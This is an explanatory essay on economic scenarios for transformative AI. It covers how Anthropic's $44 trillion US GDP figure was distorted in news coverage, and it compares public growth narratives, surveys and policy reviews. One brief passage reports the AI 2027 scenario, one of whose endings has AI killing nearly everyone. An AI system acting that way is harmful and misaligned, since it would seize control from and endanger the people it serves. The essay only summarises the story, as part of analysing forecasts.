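Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet that covers a longer period. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in a single year before 2043. Unlike output, energy consumption doesn't depend on how statisticians value new products.

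## From model to headline: the 44 trillion dollar economy

On October 17, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok that the US economy could produce $44 trillion a year by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion. News sites from Pakistan to Poland repeated the number. Several presented it as a forecast, and two described it as a near doubling of the economy. The number came from the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek and colleagues had published about five weeks earlier.

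### Three numbers multiplied

The model starts from the same kind of multiplication as Acemoglu's estimate. It needs three numbers for 2030:

- Tasks affected is the share of the economy's work, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with.
- Diffusion is the share of that work for which people actually use AI. If AI can review contracts and firms use it for four contracts in ten, diffusion for that task is 40 percent.
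- Gain per task measures how much cheaper the work becomes, as a logarithm. A gain of 0.30 means that the same money buys 35 percent more of the task, and 0.80 means that it buys 2.2 times as much.

Labor earns 60 percent of income in the model, so the effect on productivity is

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × tasks affected × diffusion × gain per task

A fourth number, the automation share, is the fraction of AI's work that it does without a person.

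| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| Automation share | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
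| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Each of the first three inputs is 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but together they make the product 20 times as large. Much of the gap between the view that AI barely matters and the view that it transforms the economy comes from multiplying moderate differences of opinion.

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable and firms add more of it. Capital earns the other 40 percent of income, so in the modest scenario a 0.7 percent rise in TFP and a 2.3 percent rise in capital give 0.7 + 0.4 × 2.3, or the 1.6 percent in the table. The same calculation gives 8.6 and 35.9 percent for the other two scenarios, a little above the model's exact answers, partly because more people are out of work in those scenarios. In all three, more than half of the extra GDP comes from added capital.

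The automation share has a large effect on wages and on the amount of capital the economy needs, even though it doesn't appear in the TFP formula. When AI helps a lawyer review a contract, the lawyer still earns the fee. When AI reviews it alone, the whole fee goes to the owners of the software and computers, even if the saving is tiny. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work alone and creates no new tasks for people. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI.

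Korinek and colleagues base their starting point on data. They estimate from records of how people use Claude that AI affected 14 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. They set diffusion at 10 percent, below the share of firms that report using AI, because those firms use it for few of their tasks. Multiplying the two percentages puts AI's share of the work today at about 1.4 percent. The 2030 values are assumptions, under which that share rises to 4, 12 or 30 percent.

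The scenarios differ little at first. On the paper's curves, AI would be doing about 2 percent of the work by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 3 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing. Usage surveys should reveal which path the economy is on sooner than GDP does, since other shocks can easily hide a difference this small.

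### What the 15 percent rests on

"The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them," Korinek and colleagues write. They think it is currently impossible to rule out any of the three.

The 15.4 percent is the growth rate over the twelve months to January 2030. On the paper's curves, the product of the three inputs doubles in that year, from 0.12 to 0.24. From mid-2026 to January 2030, GDP rises by 40 percent, or about 10 percent a year. This growth is limited because diffusion can't pass 100 percent and the model caps the tasks affected at 62 percent, which is all cognitive work. If the gain per task stayed at 0.80, the product could only about double once more. The paper's statement that incomes would double every five years is therefore conditional on the 15 percent rate continuing.

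Hardly any of the growth comes from faster research. In the model, research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so an economy that is a third larger spends a third more on research. Under the economy-wide estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, the extra spending would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent. But those gains take decades to build up, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent higher.

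New ideas in the model also never make AI better or let it do more tasks, so the model lacks the research loop and can't generate a singularity. Korinek and colleagues say that any gains from AI improving itself are "hard-coded" into the gain per task. Someone who enters 0.80 for that gain has assumed the result of such a loop without modeling how it would work. Korinek and Jones have each co-written other models that do generate a singularity, so whether these economists get 15 percent or a singularity depends on which loops they include.

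The supply of capital has received too little scrutiny. In the model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output. Without AI, GDP in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion at 2025 prices, so a 56 percent increase in capital would add about $66 trillion. Building that much in three and a half years would take almost $19 trillion a year on top of normal investment, which is more than half of US GDP and more than twelve times Bain's upper estimate of yearly spending on AI infrastructure.

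The paper doesn't explain where the savings would come from, though it allows for foreign money. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would permit. They argue that AI needs mostly computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and companies can build in a year or two.

They also reran the scenario with other settings. If capital responds a third as strongly, GDP ends up 21 percent above the no-AI path, or about $41 trillion, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below that path instead of 10 percent above it. If capital is available without limit at an unchanged return, GDP reaches about $48 trillion. Even the low setting needs $39 trillion of extra capital, so the difficulty remains.

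### The public page and its critics

General readers are more likely to see Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, where they can enter their own expectations and get a projection of the economy in 2030. It presents the scenarios as economies of $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in 2025 dollars.

The page also states that the extreme scenario "would likely require recursively self-improving AI", a judgment that doesn't come from the equations. It is a reasonable guess about how AI could become so capable in under four years, but it makes the scenario depend on the research loop, whose present strength is disputed. The calculation would give the same $44.4 trillion if the capability came from larger training runs alone.

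The page is less precise than the paper about the speed of growth. It describes 15 percent growth as doubling the economy every 4.5 years but omits the condition that the rate would have to last, and the economy doesn't double within the scenario.

At the end, the page thanks eighteen economists who commented on a draft, and reports criticisms that remain open:

- The model doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a coarse picture of what losing a job costs them.
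- Occupations exposed to AI might grow instead of shrinking.
- Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.
- The model leaves out the extra demand that data center construction creates.
- More than one reviewer thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The last objection, that the economists left out the mechanism that could best justify such a large figure, matters most for anyone quoting $44 trillion. Adding that mechanism could raise the result, but the extra growth would still need capital. The criticisms on the page aren't attributed to individual reviewers, who included Acemoglu and Moll. Moll has bet against explosive growth. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported Moll and Imas's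 dismissal of double-digit growth alongside the scenarios.

Much of the September coverage preserved the range. Fortune put it in the headline, and Axios reported the modest scenario's 1.6 percent gain over an economy without AI. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) described the separate scenarios and put the harm to jobs and wages in its headline. Even OODA Loop's *A new Anthropic model*, a one-paragraph brief, described both ends of the range. These writers were working from a page that showed three scenarios side by side, whereas the source in October was a speech that gave one number.

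### A lecture in Bangkok

Clark was giving the Per Jacobsson Foundation Lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. Much of what he said there was in favor of regulation. On a panel with the head of the IMF the day before, he had said that his children's toys are more regulated than the AI he works on, according to Boston 25 News' *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026).

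His own statement about GDP was conditional. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* quotes him as saying that one internal model "suggests" the economy could reach $44 trillion "if AI models diffuse into the economy in the coming year". His condition is looser than the paper's, in which diffusion takes three and a half years to reach 60 percent. The word "internal" was also misleading by then, since anyone could run the model online.

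Clark then said that so much growth would need new industries and inventions. That is a common view among economists, but it doesn't describe this scenario, in which research contributes almost nothing and AI creates no new tasks for people. GDP rises because machines do existing office work more cheaply, with much more capital.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) also put his line "The singularity is here" in the headline. Clark meant that AI had begun to speed up science and its own development. A reader who saw the word next to the GDP figure could easily conclude that Anthropic's economists had modeled a singularity, although their equations rule one out.

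Clark himself had made a much lower forecast. According to the notes for *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, an earlier interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent a year. At that pace the economy would reach roughly $35 trillion to $38 trillion by 2030. Clark may have changed his mind since, but quoting a scenario doesn't show that he has.

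### How the wording changed

Most of the coverage comes from a Reuters story. The Azerbaijani outlet Report relayed it in *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which cites Reuters as saying that one of Anthropic's internal models was "forecasting that under certain conditions" AI could raise US output by almost 50 percent. The wording had already changed from "suggests" to "forecasting", though the story still made the result conditional and later added that the figure assumed continued progress in the technology.

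Other outlets differed in how they reported the condition. In Singapore, Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI迅速发展可大幅增进美国经济产出* kept both the condition and the word "forecasts". In Romania, the headline of Income Magazine's *Anthropic* left out the condition and has AI propelling US GDP to $44 trillion. In Poland, TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* called the number a forecast but explained that it assumes further rapid progress. It also reported that Anthropic was said to be preparing to sell shares to the public in November, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, which is useful context because the company's scenario has owners of capital receiving nearly all the gains.

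Three more versions probably come from a single rewrite, because they all go on to quote the head of TikTok on scientific breakthroughs. They are The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030*, BOL News' *Anthropic* and The AZB's *Anthropic Co-Founder Predicts AI Could Boost US Economy to $44 Trillion*.

| Outlet | Name for the figure | Condition | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
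| Financial Express | scenario, "not a prediction" | rapid improvement and adoption | 32.4% above an economy without AI |
| Asianet Newsable | extreme scenario | implied by "extreme" | nearly 50%, from $30.77 trillion |
| Report, from Reuters | forecast | "under certain conditions" | almost 50% |
| Lianhe Zaobao | forecast | under certain conditions | nearly 50% |
| TVN24 | forecast | continued rapid progress | from just over $30 trillion |
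| Income Magazine | estimate from a model | faster AI development | from just over $30 trillion |
| The News International | forecast | only in Clark's quotation | nearly double |
| BOL News | projection | continued improvement | nearly double |
| The AZB | prediction | progress and adoption, in the closing lines | from about $30 trillion |

"Nearly double" is an error, since doubling would require an economy of more than $60 trillion. "Almost 50 percent" is roughly correct as a comparison with today's economy, but as a measure of AI's effect, it includes growth that would have happened anyway. Without AI, the model's economy would grow by about $2.8 trillion between 2025 and 2030. AI adds another $10.9 trillion, which is the paper's 32 percent.

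Financial Express gave the best account. It named the published tool behind Clark's "internal" model, gave all three scenarios with their gains over an economy without AI, and noted that the figures use 2025 prices. Its one serious error was to say that AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks. In the paper, AI can affect 80 percent of cognitive work by 2030 and people use it for 60 percent of that, so AI performs 48 percent of cognitive work, nine tenths of that share without a person. Anthropic's page had described AI as more productive than people at most knowledge tasks and doing "nearly all of them autonomously". Financial Express repeated that phrase accurately in one place, but elsewhere it confused the share of AI's work done autonomously with the share of all knowledge work done by AI.

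### Five recurring changes

The same few changes account for most of the distance between the paper and the headlines, and they can happen to any growth estimate.

- A scenario becomes a forecast. "Suggests" turned into "forecasting" at Reuters, "forecasts" in The News International's headline and "predicts" in The AZB's. Each step implies a likelihood that Korinek and colleagues declined to give.
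- The condition drops out or becomes vague. "Under certain conditions" is honest, but it doesn't tell a reader that AI would have to go from doing 1.4 percent of the economy's work to doing 30 percent in three and a half years.
- The baseline changes. The same extreme economy is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, 40 percent larger than in mid-2026 and 49 percent larger than in 2024. Only the 32 percent measures AI's effect.
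- A level and a rate get mixed up. An economy that ends up a third larger after one fast transition becomes an economy that doubles every four and a half years.
- The range shrinks to one end. Most of the October stories don't mention the $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion scenarios. Their headlines also leave out the rest of the extreme one, in which 11.9 percent of workers are unemployed.

All of these changes can happen without bad faith. A reporter who has a few hundred words to summarize a speech has good reasons to pick the most striking number and compare it with something familiar, such as the size of today's economy.

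### A low estimate, misread

Changing the baseline distorts a modest estimate even more. If a reporter treated the modest scenario the way most outlets treated the extreme one, the headline could be that even Anthropic's most cautious scenario has AI lifting US GDP by 11 percent, or $3.3 trillion, from $30.77 trillion to $34.1 trillion in 2030. Both GDP figures would be accurate. But $2.8 trillion of the increase is the ordinary growth that the model assumes without AI, and AI adds about half a trillion dollars, or 1.6 percent.

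The swap exaggerates AI's effect almost sevenfold here, but by a factor of about 1.4 in the extreme scenario, because AI accounts for most of the growth there.

A skeptic could distort the same scenario in the other direction by confusing a growth rate with a level of GDP. The abstract's "less than half a point" of extra GDP growth refers to the 0.4 points added to the growth rate in the final year. By then the economy has been growing slightly faster for several years, so someone who reads the phrase as less than half a percent of GDP shrinks the gain to under a third of its size. A reader could make the opposite mistake with Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.66 percent by taking it for an annual figure, which would make his estimate ten times too large.

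## Optimistic and pessimistic stories among the public

Interviews with AI executives, posts on X and viral essays give simpler accounts of AI-driven growth than economic models do. They reach far more people than a working paper does, and most are not based on equations.

Readers tend to sort these accounts into optimistic and pessimistic, and each label covers two different views. Some pessimists expect AI to add little to growth. Acemoglu is the best-known example, and *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against reading too much into recent productivity figures. Other pessimists expect very fast growth and fear its consequences, such as mass unemployment, concentrated wealth or catastrophe. Similarly, a person can be optimistic about how fast the economy will grow without being optimistic about who will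 benefit.

### Fast growth and good pay are separate questions

In the model behind Anthropic's scenarios, the two are only loosely connected. The table compares total pay and GDP in 2030 with what they would be without AI. The third row comes from a footnote in which Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's job losses and a limited supply of capital.

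| Economy in 2030 | GDP | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | +0.6% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | +1.4% |
| Substantial, but AI mostly replaces people and capital is scarce | +7.2% | about −7% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | +0.5% |

Workers do worst in an economy with middling growth. AI there does 90 percent of its work alone, creates no new tasks for people and brings only moderate savings on each task, so employers cut staff without getting much more output. To restore the income of office and professional workers, the government would have to transfer 84 percent of the extra GDP to them. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would be enough, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent ahead. That transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response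 to a new technology.

Some critics object to fast growth even if people share the gains. O'Neill and colleagues argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because economies that learn to use resources more efficiently tend to produce more instead of using less. They also want a wealth tax and a basic income if machines replace most workers. Their chart plots five possible paths for world income, from modest growth to human extinction. They based some of the curves on equations and others on verbal descriptions, but the chart doesn't show which.

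### Six claims and what lies behind them

| Who | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, possibly with very high unemployment | no model given |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | growth of 30 percent a year or more | economists' growth models, none of his own |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | economic doublings in the 2030s | no model given |
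| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and Tesla | US growth of about 4 percent in 2027 | none disclosed |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four others | AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon surpasses people | forecasts of computing and research speed, not a growth model |
| Citrini Research, an investment research firm | a crash by June 2028, with 10.2 percent unemployment | a fictional memo, no equations |

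Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is optimistic about growth but pessimistic about jobs. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The Decoder highlighted his scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job. In January 2026, he again said AI could bring both fast growth and high unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*.

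Amodei's combination is possible in theory, since his company's extreme scenario includes it. But that scenario came more than a year after the interview, and both results follow from its assumptions that AI will be very capable and will mostly replace people.

Amodei doesn't treat the job losses as fixed. In an essay that Fortune (2026) described, he wrote that AI companies should steer business customers toward new products and revenue rather than just savings on labor, and that all of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In the model's terms, steering customers this way would lower the automation share, and the founders' pledge would redistribute some of the capital income, but only as much as its owners chose to give away.

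Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not caused any material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*, saw a sharp tension between this finding and Amodei's warnings. The tension is smaller than it looks, because McCrory was describing unemployment so far and Amodei's warnings cover a five-year period ending in 2030. If unemployment is still low in 2029, those warnings will be hard to defend.

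Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) relies most openly on economics. He wrote that growth of 30 percent a year or more follows fairly straightforwardly from economists' models, though he allowed that regulation and other frictions might delay it. That growth does follow from models in which machines can replace all workers cheaply. In the earlier investment-loop example, growth of about 30 percent requires a machine worker that costs about $16,000. At $160,000, the same equations give 2 percent. The essay's argument therefore needs separate evidence that machine workers will be cheap enough.

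"Doublings" are harder to compare with other forecasts because a doubling can take any length of time. One doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year, and two require about 15 percent, the top of Amodei's range. A doubling every year requires 100 percent. Douglas's claim is therefore compatible with the forecasts of people who would disagree strongly with one another.

Musk's forecast of 4 percent growth is much lower than the others, but it is for a specific year, 2027. The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026) compared it with the Federal Reserve's median projection of 2.4 percent for that year, with individual projections from 2 to 2.9 percent, and noted that Musk gave no grounds for his figure. It matches the low end of Moll and Imas's baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, but Musk expects that rate unusually soon. A boom in data center construction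 could also bring growth close to 4 percent in 2027 before AI had made anyone more productive. Musk's number would then be right, but it would be little evidence of AI's usefulness.

He has also said that AI could expand the world economy by 20 to 30 percent. The claim, as reported, does not include a time frame. A 25 percent gain would add about 4.6 percentage points to annual growth if it took five years, and about 0.9 points if it took twenty-five.

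*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario about AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues estimated the size of that speedup and how much computing power AI companies would have. They wrote the economic consequences as narrative instead of deriving them from a production function. The scenario is very optimistic about the speed of progress, but in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone.

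The scenario reached a general audience through interviews such as Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, which the New York Times ran under a headline forecasting "Total A.I. Domination" for 2027. It has since entered the economics literature, where Korinek and colleagues list it among the works best used to benchmark their extreme scenario. The story and the economists' model both assume large gains in AI, so the model can't confirm the story, though a reader who sees them side by side might take them as independent support for very fast growth.

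### The crash that a story helped to cause

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that James Van Geelen of Citrini Research and Alap Shah published on February 22, 2026, takes the form of a memo written in June 2028. In it, AI agents replace large numbers of white-collar workers, who stop spending. Mortgages go bad, as do loans to companies owned by private equity, and US share prices fall 38 percent from their peak. The preface calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

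The Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points on the Monday, and only 27 percent of stocks rose, according to DePorre (2026), who called the essay the primary reason for the selling. The index fell by less than 2 percent, but some companies lost far more. In the financial newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas listed falls of 6.6 percent for the delivery company DoorDash and 9 percent for the private equity firm KKR, and said that 16 million people had read the essay on X.

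The essay doesn't explain the whole drop. TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media spent most of the day blaming the dispute over President Trump's tariffs. Investors had also been selling software shares for months, and by the Tuesday these were down 24 percent for the year, according to Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026). Still, the pattern of losses suggests that the essay contributed, since delivery apps and private equity loans fail in the story, and tariffs don't obviously threaten either. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

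Citrini's argument is about demand, which most growth models leave out. Van Geelen and Shah call the extra output "ghost GDP" because it appears in national statistics but doesn't circulate among people who would spend it. Companies use AI to cut staff, the lost wages reduce sales, and companies respond by cutting more staff, a process Shah called "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". Fortune (2026) covered the idea on the day of the sell-off and called Van Geelen the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack.

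Several things can limit the fall in spending when AI replaces workers. Money that firms save on wages goes to lower prices, shareholders or investment, all of which lead to spending. Central banks can also cut interest rates, and governments can send people money. But these may work slowly. Shareholders usually spend a smaller part of an extra dollar than workers do, and a laid-off manager cuts spending at once, while a new factory takes years to plan. A recession on the way to a richer economy is therefore possible. A permanent collapse in spending while output rises is much less likely, because firms don't keep producing what nobody buys.

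Anthropic's model can't test Citrini's story because, as Korinek and colleagues state, it omits the feedback in which disruption depresses demand and makes the job losses worse. In their extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent at the start of 2030, slightly higher than in Citrini's, but the economy is a third larger. Similar layoffs accompany a boom in one account and a crash in the other almost entirely because the accounts differ on what happens to spending. Citrini's version also requires AI to displace people about a year and a half sooner.

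The trading firm Citadel Securities disputed the speed of the disruption the essay predicted. It argued that technology that improves itself doesn't spread through the economy in the same self-reinforcing way. It cited St. Louis Fed survey data in which the share of people using AI daily at work looked stable. If mass displacement were imminent, the firm argued, that share should have risen sharply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, treated the reply as decisive, while one investor quoted by Reuters said he would take the essay "seriously, not literally". The survey data are good evidence against a crisis that had already begun in early 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, since a stable share can start to climb.

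### Why some stories spread

The economist Robert Shiller has argued since 2017 that popular stories can affect the economy directly, and he used the mathematics of epidemics to describe how they spread. People who hear a story pass it on for a while, then lose interest. If each teller passes it to 1.2 new people on average, 1,000 tellers become about 6,200 after ten rounds, but if the average is 0.8, they shrink to about 110. The average falls as fewer people are left who haven't heard the story, so even the most contagious stories peak and fade.

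A story spreads because people want to repeat it, whether or not it is accurate, and conditions such as "if diffusion reaches 60 percent" make it harder to repeat. This helps explain why people dropped the conditions on the $44 trillion figure so quickly.

Shiller also found that some stories return in new forms. In *Narrative Economics* (2019) he traced the fear that machines will take people's jobs from the nineteenth century to the age of AI, and suggested that in the 1930s this fear made people spend less and so deepened the Depression. If that is right, a story like Citrini's could help cause a milder version of the events it describes. One bad day on the stock market falls far short of that, however. Shiller also relies heavily on how often phrases appear in old newspapers and books, and the stories they reflect may be a result of hard times as well as a cause.

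Specific details probably help a story spread. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues studied AI coverage in five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that articles discussed benefits more often than risks, but described the risks more specifically. Their study ended years before ChatGPT, but the Citrini memo fits the pattern, since it has an exact date and gives an unemployment rate to one decimal place.

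### What insiders see, and what everyone has to gain

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the public had not recognized how close AI was to the end of its exponential improvement, by which he meant systems as capable as human experts. Many people at AI companies also feel they know something that others don't.

Moll and Imas agree with insiders that AI capabilities are exploding but doubt that the other conditions for double-digit growth will be met soon. On that view, insiders can be right about the capabilities they see every day and wrong about how much those capabilities will raise GDP. Insiders also work in an unusual field. Software has clear goals and quick tests, its workers adopted AI early, and a new program needs no factory. A programmer who has watched AI take over most of the coding may expect the same in nursing or building, where those advantages are missing. O'Neill and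 colleagues instead attribute the disagreement to economists' failure to anticipate AI as general as a person. That can't be the whole explanation, because the economists in Karger's survey forecast growth of only about 3.5 percent even when told to assume such AI.

The people and companies making these claims also have differing interests. An AI company that is raising money benefits when investors believe in enormous growth. Warnings about job losses are harder to read as sales talk because they invite regulation, though they also advertise how capable the product is. Citrini sells research, and Van Geelen had recently claimed a gain of more than 200 percent on his own investments since May 2023. Citadel Securities makes money from trading shares. Economists who have predicted modest effects have reputations to protect, and Moll also has a large bet. These interests don't show that anyone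 is wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to claims that other people can check.

### What 10,980 Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23, 2026. Respondents answered five questions that required no knowledge of economics, none of them about GDP. The economists then converted the answers into inputs for their model.

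| Question | Median answer for 2030 | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| How many of eight listed tasks will AI do as well as a professional? | 6 | about a third of them to all |
| For what share of the tasks it can do will people use it at work? | 40% | 22–61% |
| How much of that work will AI do without people? | 47% | 25–65% |
| How much time does AI save on a task that suits it? | about a third | 9–64% |
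| How long will a displaced worker need to find a job in a new occupation? | 8 months | 5–20 months |

The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. For the discovery, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to manage it by 2030 and 40 percent said it never would.

The economists turned six tasks out of eight into a model input by multiplying 6/8 by 0.95, because people will keep doing some office work in person, and by 0.62, the share of pay that goes to cognitive work. The result, 0.44, falls between the substantial and extreme scenarios. They then ran the model once for each person who had answered all five questions about 2030. The median result was an economy 8.6 percent larger than without AI and growing 5.3 percent a year, very close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranged from 3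 to 10 percent.

It would be easy to report that Americans expect growth of 5 percent, and it would be wrong. The figure is what the model implies from their answers, and several choices along the way affect it:

- Only 3,259 people are behind the growth figures. The survey asked the others about 2027, or they answered "not sure" too often, and people with firm opinions about AI may differ from those without.
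- The question about time saved was about today's AI, but the answer became the gain per task in 2030. Anyone who expects AI to improve therefore counts as more pessimistic than they are.
- Opinion on that question was far apart. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI saved no time, and 49 percent thought it at least halved the time needed. The median falls almost exactly on the border between two answers, so a few different respondents could have moved it a long way if the economists had not smoothed the data.
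- People expected less of AI in their own work. Among employed people in cognitive occupations, the median respondent thought AI would be able to do tasks that fill 27 percent of their own hours by 2030, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent of such work. Using the lower figure would cut the model's productivity gain by more than half.

The last gap is common in surveys about new technology, and it isn't clear which answer is more accurate. People know their own jobs well, but they may also prefer not to think of them as replaceable.

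### The public beside the experts

People can expect AI to become capable without expecting it to transform the world. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute finding that about 80 percent of each group surveyed thought the world would look little different by the end of 2030. The question was about the world in general, not GDP, and the report is second-hand. Still, the finding is consistent with the Morning Consult answers, in which the median person thinks AI will be able to do most of the tasks but that people will use it for less than half of them.

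The larger difference between the public and experts is over who gains. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 69 percent of AI experts but only 21 percent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy over the next 20 years. For a positive effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 and 23 percent. Someone pessimistic about AI's economic effect may doubt a forecast of 10 percent growth, or may believe it but doubt that they will benefit. A poll that covers only whether AI will be good for the economy can't distinguish these two views.

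### Do forecasts change anyone's mind?

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, a survey experiment with about 2,400 US adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. The forecasts made people somewhat more anxious about losing jobs to machines, but barely changed when they expected the losses to come or how much they supported policies such as retraining and a basic income.

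Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines about AI as a threat to humanity in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

Both experiments measured opinions soon after participants read a story once. Outside a survey, people hear the same story many times and from people they trust. Neither experiment gave participants a growth rate or a GDP figure, so they can't show how a number like 10 percent a year or $44 trillion affects beliefs.

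## How policymakers receive and use the models

Few officials read growth models. Their staff condense the papers into reviews and tables, and budget forecasters then have to reduce predictions ranging from almost no effect to a singularity to one growth rate for each year. Both staff and forecasters can leave out the conditions behind a result, or the distinction between a higher level of output and a higher growth rate.

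### A growth rate in a table of levels

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the economists who advise the US president, lists nine estimates of how much AI could raise GDP. Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements estimates 20 to 45 percent. The last row is Hanson's 2001 model, entered as "≥45%", and the text gives the overall range as 1 percent to more than 45 percent.

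Hanson's 45 percent is growth per year, while the other eight figures are changes in the level of GDP. An economy growing 45 percent a year would be 41 times as large after ten years, not 1.45 times. A note under the table mentions the difference. In April the same analysis became a chapter of the Economic Report of the President, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The staff replaced Hanson's figure in the table with "See note" but kept the sentence that mentions more than 45 percent, a figure that no longer matches any estimate of GDP levels in the table.

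The Council keeps one of Hanson's conditions, that AI must be able to do every human task, but drops another, that computer prices halve every two years. Without cheap machines, growth can stay at about 2 percent even under full automation. The Council excludes AI this capable from its analysis, although it notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build it. Its discussion of growth does not cover the research loop. The Council therefore presents the range only for AI that partly replaces people, which is reasonable for the next few years but leaves out the case on which the models disagree most.

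The Council also used the investment boom to judge the estimates. AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, which the Council took as "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates". Half a year at that rate adds about 0.65 percent, less than Acemoglu's lowest figure. The comparison also mixes the effects of building AI with those of using it, while Acemoglu estimates only what firms gain from using it.

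Some calculations put AI spending at half or more of US growth in 2025. According to ColoradoBiz (2026), President Trump and his advisers took these as a sign of an economic renaissance that nobody should hold back.

### Conditions without numbers

*Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a review published by New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, gives no percentages in its section on growth but clearly explains why estimates differ. Gains are small if AI mainly automates existing tasks and large if it speeds up research. An official who read only this review would understand the dispute better than a reader of the American table, but would not know whether to expect a gain of 0.07 or 0.7 percentage points a year.

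Le Quesne and colleagues do include a feedback model, Trammell and Korinek's case in which machines do all production and all research. They call it a thought experiment, class it as an upper bound, and add that physical limits or diminishing returns would eventually stop the growth. Calling this one case an upper bound is fair, but reducing Trammell and Korinek's work to its most extreme result makes it easier to set aside. They reviewed many other cases, including some in which machines replace workers perfectly and growth still does not last.

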